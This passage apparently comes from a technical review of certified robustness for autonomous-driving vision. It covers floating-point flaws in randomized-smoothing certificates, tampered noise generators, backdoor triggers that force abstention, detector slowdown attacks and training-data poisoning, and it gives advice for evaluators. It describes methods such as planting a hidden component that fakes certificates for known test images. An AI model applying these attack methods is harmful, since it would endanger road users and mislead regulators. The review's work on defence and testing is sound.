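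A camera delivers only 256 brightness levels, so a car would never receive a change in the thirteenth decimal place. Attacks that use such changes matter mainly because they refute a claim of mathematical certainty. Jin and colleagues repair the linear case with interval arithmetic, which rounds every lower limit down and every upper limit up. They report the lower end of the resulting range as the radius, which reduced the attack's success to zero. Subtracting a small fixed amount from the radius is not safe in general, because rounding errors accumulate over many operations.

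Jin and colleagues' results on randomized smoothing are less convincing. At a very high noise level of σ = 7, the attack succeeded on 21.1% of certified images with 100 replicas and on 4.8% with 10,000. The test returned the most frequent label without abstaining, and counted an attack as successful if any of 1,000 slightly different images changed that label. Suppose the right label's true vote share is still 60% after the attack. A sample of 100 replicas then picks the wrong label about 2% of the time, so with fresh noise each time, 1,000 tries would almost certainly produce a "success" without any rounding error. The sharp fall in the success rate with more replicas fits sampling error as an explanation. They acknowledge that they did not study how sampling error affected the results.

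Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*, found a more fundamental problem with the proof. It relies on the overlap between the noisy copies of two images, but rounding can make it possible to tell which image a copy came from.

For example, on a computer that keeps three significant digits, a pixel value of 0.824 and noise close to −0.8 are both multiples of 0.001, so their sum is too. The noisy value can be 0.023 or 0.024, but not 0.0236. If the original pixel is 0, the noisy value is the noise itself, which can be 0.0236. A replica with that extra digit therefore can't have come from a pixel value of 0.824.

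Voráček and Hein used floating-point rounding to build a one-line classifier that subtracts 210/255 from a noisy value, adds it back and checks whether the result is unchanged. For an input of 210/255, all 100,000 noisy copies passed the check. For an input of 0, only 46% did, so the smoothed classifier gives the two inputs different labels. The inputs are 0.82 apart, but with σ = 0.5 the usual procedure certified a radius of 1.26 around 210/255. This used a looser confidence bound than Clopper–Pearson, which would have given an even larger radius.

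The effect is much stronger with many pixels. For a typical CIFAR-10 image, an attacker can choose changes of at most two brightness steps so that a replica of the original has only about a 2 in 10 million chance of also being a possible replica of the altered image. Voráček and Hein used this to construct a classifier with 100% certified accuracy at radius 3 on 1,000 test images, grouped into two classes, even though each image had an adversarial example within a distance of 1.

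An attacker with a sticker cannot exploit this unless the network reacts to such tiny digits, and there is no sign that ordinary networks do. The danger is that a dishonest developer who knows the regulator's test images could give a normal network a hidden component that recognises those images and produces false certificates for them.

The repair is to draw each noisy pixel from a fixed list of whole-number brightness values, with probabilities calculated precisely enough to bound the error. Rounding is then part of the base classifier, so the proof applies again. For the one-line classifier, the repaired method correctly certifies a radius of only 0.6. On an ordinary CIFAR-10 network at σ = 0.25, it certified 60.0% of images at radius 0.5, compared with 60.2% for the usual method.

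Voráček and Hein describe the extra computing time as negligible, but this is true only if the developer reuses the same noise for every image:

| Network and replicas | Usual method | Repaired, noise reused | Repaired, fresh noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 100,000 | 9.82 s | 9.87 s | 31.70 s |
| ImageNet, 10,000 | 8.65 s | 8.67 s | 129 s |

Reusing noise is acceptable when a developer certifies a test set offline. On the road, the defence needs fresh noise for every frame, and this implementation then takes 15 times as long on ImageNet. Preparing the noise in advance is hardly practical either, because an hour of noise for 27 replicas per frame would fill almost 900 gigabytes at two bytes per value.

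### Tampered and predictable random numbers

The smoothing guarantee also fails if the noise does not have the distribution assumed in the formula. If the true noise level is half the stated one, the replicas agree more often than they should, and near a flat decision boundary the reported radius is twice the real one.

Dahiya and colleagues produced errors of this kind by altering the random number generator in a widely used software library. To create one noise value, the software draws 64 random bits. Eight select a slice of the bell curve, one sets the sign, and the other 55 choose a position within the slice. One attack changed negative signs to positive, and another altered the slice so that more values fell near zero. The attacker needs access to the generator, for instance through a software supplier or cloud provider, but needs no knowledge of the network.

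On 500 CIFAR-10 images, the strongest attack inflated the radius by more than half for 28% of the images that kept their label. The largest increase was 81-fold, but this is a poor measure of the danger because that image's original radius was at most 0.01. No reported radius can exceed 0.80 with σ = 0.25 and 10,000 replicas. The mildest versions of the two attacks inflated the radius by more than half for 9% and 7% of images.

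Three standard tests from NIST, the US standards institute, missed the tampering at their minimum recommended length of 100 bits but detected every version of it with a million bits. Dahiya and colleagues emphasise the failures. The noise for a single 224 by 224 colour image uses almost ten million random bits, so a developer has plenty of data to test. However, the full set of tests takes hours, so it can't be run while driving. Testing the finished noise also helps, though one common test missed the mildest attack with 5,000 samples.

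Even a generator with the right distribution can be predictable. Most generators compute their whole sequence from a starting number called a seed, and developers often fix the seed to make experiments repeatable. If a car starts with a known seed, an attacker may be able to calculate the exact noise for a future frame. The attack then has to fool only the replicas made with that noise, instead of the average over all possible noise, and the theorem no longer applies.

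A secret seed from a hardware source would prevent the simplest version of this attack. Stronger protection takes more computation. Dahiya and colleagues estimate that the pools of randomness used in cryptography take several thousand instructions per value. At that rate, 27 replicas of a 224 by 224 image at 30 frames per second would take hundreds of billions of instructions every second.

### Forcing the system to abstain

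An attacker who cannot produce a wrong label may still be able to prevent a certified one. With randomized smoothing, pushing the vote towards a tie can be enough to make the system abstain. *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors* (Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz, 2021) describes how to cause abstentions through a backdoor, a weakness planted during training that stays inactive until a trigger, in this case a white square of 4 by 4 pixels, appears in the image.

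In the simpler version, the attacker adds training images that contain the trigger and have random labels. The network learns no stable answer for such images, so certification fails. The attacker must be able to add training data and later place the trigger in view, for example as a sticker on a sign.

Lorenz and colleagues tested this on photographs of German traffic signs, adding poisoned images equal to 1% of the training set. The certificates covered changes of up to 0.005 in every pixel value. For a network trained to be easy to certify, the share of certified images fell from 83.0% to 40.8% when the trigger was present, but only to 82.2% without it. A developer who tested only clean images would hardly notice the change. According to the abstract, poisoning 1% of the data can reduce the certified share by up to 95 percentage points. In the detailed results, that figure comes from a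 stronger attacker who controls the whole training process, while poisoned data alone lowers the share by up to 85 points.

These experiments used certifiers that analyse the network's weights. Lorenz and colleagues think similar backdoors are likely to work against randomized smoothing, but they did not test this.

The harm depends on what the system does when it abstains. If the first method takes time c, the fallback takes time f, and a share a of frames needs the fallback, the average time per frame is

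c + a × f.

If processing a frame takes 20 milliseconds, the fallback adds 60, and the vote abstains on 2% of frames, the average is 21.2 milliseconds per frame. If an attack makes the vote abstain on every frame, the average rises to 80 milliseconds, and the car falls behind a 30-frame-per-second camera. A fallback that hands control to the driver could fail differently, because one trigger on a busy road would affect every car with the same network.

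Three existing methods for finding or removing backdoors did not solve the problem. The most successful one removed inactive parts of a digit-recognition network, which raised the certified share of triggered images from 15.6% to 38.0%, compared with 90.8% for clean images. Lorenz and colleagues recommend designing the fallback to handle the full load, and suggest proving an upper limit on how often an attacker can force the system to abstain.

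### Making a detector miss its deadline

Object detectors usually propose many overlapping boxes for each object and then remove the duplicates. *Can't Slow Me Down*, by Wang, Wang and colleagues, explains that the removal time is constant up to a certain point, then grows with the square of the number of boxes. An attacker can exploit this by adding a pattern that makes the detector propose more than a thousand nonexistent objects. The attacks in the study require the detector's gradients. The paper cites an earlier attack of this type that raised the crash rate of a camera-based driving system to 95%.

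A defence that already uses most of its time budget is easier to delay. Suppose one run takes 14 milliseconds for the network and 1 millisecond to remove duplicates, and that the second time grows with the square of the number of boxes. If a single run has 19.3 milliseconds to remove duplicates before the next frame arrives, the attacker needs 4.4 times the normal number of boxes to cause a delay. If the defence runs two replicas one after the other, each has less than 2.7 milliseconds to remove duplicates, and 1.6 times the normal number is enough. A certificate for the label does not limit this delay.

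Calculations take most of the time on small boards, but on desktop graphics cards most of it goes to moving data between the graphics processor and the main processor, so a faster processor only shifts the bottleneck from calculation to data transfer. The simplest protection is to cap the number of bounding boxes, which also gives the scheduler a fixed worst-case running time. But a low cap could discard real pedestrians in a crowded street, especially if fake objects fill the list first.

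Wang and colleagues found that attacks can create false objects more easily in the background than on real objects. Their defence, Underload, therefore concentrates adversarial training on the background. This produced the rise from 13 to 43 frames per second mentioned earlier, but it also lowers accuracy when there is no attack. On BDD, a set of driving scenes, one YOLO model's detection score without an attack fell from 50.7 to 34.6. Under two of the attacks, its score rose from about 7 to between 25 and 29. The defence is empirical, so a new attack could still cause more delay than those tested.

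### Poisoned training data

Mehra, Kailkhura and colleagues (2020), in *How Robust are Randomized Smoothing based Defenses to Data Poisoning?*, reduced certified radii by slightly altering the training images of one class. The labels stayed correct, and on CIFAR-10 no pixel value changed by more than 0.03. The attacker solves two problems together, predicting what network the victim would train on the altered images (the inner problem) and adjusting the images to minimise that network's average certified radius (the outer problem).

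The table shows results for CIFAR-10 images of ships at σ = 0.25. Accuracy here is the share of these images that the smoothed classifier labels correctly with a certified radius above zero.

| Training method | Average radius, clean data | Average radius, poisoned | Accuracy, clean data | Accuracy, poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise training | 0.52 | 0.06 | 86% | 27% |
| Training that maximises the radius | 0.59 | 0.38 | 84% | 72% |
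| Adversarial training | 0.50 | 0.27 | 79% | 56% |

The poisoned network's certificates are still valid. Its radii are small because the decision boundary has moved closer to the ship images. With noise training, the average change needed to fool the smoothed classifier fell from 1.75 to 0.13. The attacker must be able to alter training data but does not need to know exactly how the victim will train, since images optimised against one training method also weakened networks trained with the others.

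A developer can detect this attack by measuring certified accuracy separately for each class. If the other nine classes are unaffected, overall accuracy falls by only about six percentage points, which could look like an ordinary training problem. The test images must come from a trustworthy source, because an attacker who also controls them can hide the damage. The combined certificates of Rose and Oprea address tampering with training data directly, but developers still need to curate the data because any such proof covers only limited tampering.

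### Voting without a proof

A vote over a few noisy images can improve robustness even without a certificate. It helps most against attacks that fool only a minority of replicas. If an attack makes each replica wrong with probability 0.3, a majority vote of five is wrong 16% of the time. But if the probability is 0.7, a larger vote makes the attack more reliable, because a vote of five is wrong 84% of the time and a vote of 27 is wrong about 99% of the time.

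An adaptive attacker aims for that second situation by averaging the gradient over many random draws. Athalye and colleagues used this method to defeat defences that relied on randomness. It takes more computation, but the attacker can do it in advance. The attack by Ghiasi and colleagues uses 400 copies at each of 300 steps, or 120,000 copies for each wrong label it tries. At the speeds measured on an A100, this takes minutes, whereas the car has 33 milliseconds to respond.

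*Randomized Smoothing under Attack* (Maho, Furon and Le Merrer, 2022) tested smoothing as a practical defence against black-box attackers, who can only query the classifier. The settings that gave high certified robustness were very different from those that defeated the attacks while keeping the classifier accurate. Tuning a vote to stop known attacks may therefore leave almost no certified radius, and a setting with a large certified radius may be too inaccurate to use.

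Uncertified defences also depend on how much effort attackers are willing to spend. Tramèr and colleagues had to design a separate attack for each defence they broke. AI agents that can write and test code could greatly reduce this effort, which would put at risk any defence that has survived only because few experts attacked it. Greater skill at writing attacks gives no advantage within a correctly computed certified radius.

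### Testing a certified system

Testers should first attack the system inside its claimed radius. Among 500 certificates at α = 0.001, at most 0.5 should be false on average, and the chance of four or more is below 0.2%. If testers find four counterexamples, the implementation is almost certainly faulty. They should confirm each one with many fresh replicas, so that they don't count an unlucky vote as a successful attack. The one-line classifier of Voráček and Hein is also a useful check, because any certified radius above 0.82 at 210/255 means the arithmetic is unsound.

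Testers should then exceed the bound with smooth changes in brightness, patches two and four times the assumed area, and several patches at once. For each kind of attack, they should report how often the system is right, is wrong with a certificate, is wrong without one, and abstains. Certified accuracy on clean images does not distinguish the last three, although they have very different consequences for a car.

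Timing tests should use attacks designed to cause delays and abstentions, and run on the vehicle's own computer with its other tasks active. The longest observed time and the longest run of frames without an answer matter more than the averages. Testers should also let the fallback handle every frame for several minutes, since an attacker can keep a trigger in view for that long.

The evaluator should keep the test images secret from the developer and take them from a different source than the training data. Results for each class would reveal the poisoning attack of Mehra and colleagues, but not a backdoor whose trigger never appears in the test set. To find such a backdoor, the evaluator would need the training data and records of how the developer trained the network. The evaluator should also record the noise that actually reaches the network and test at least 100,000 values, the sample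 size Dahiya and colleagues suggest for Gaussian noise.
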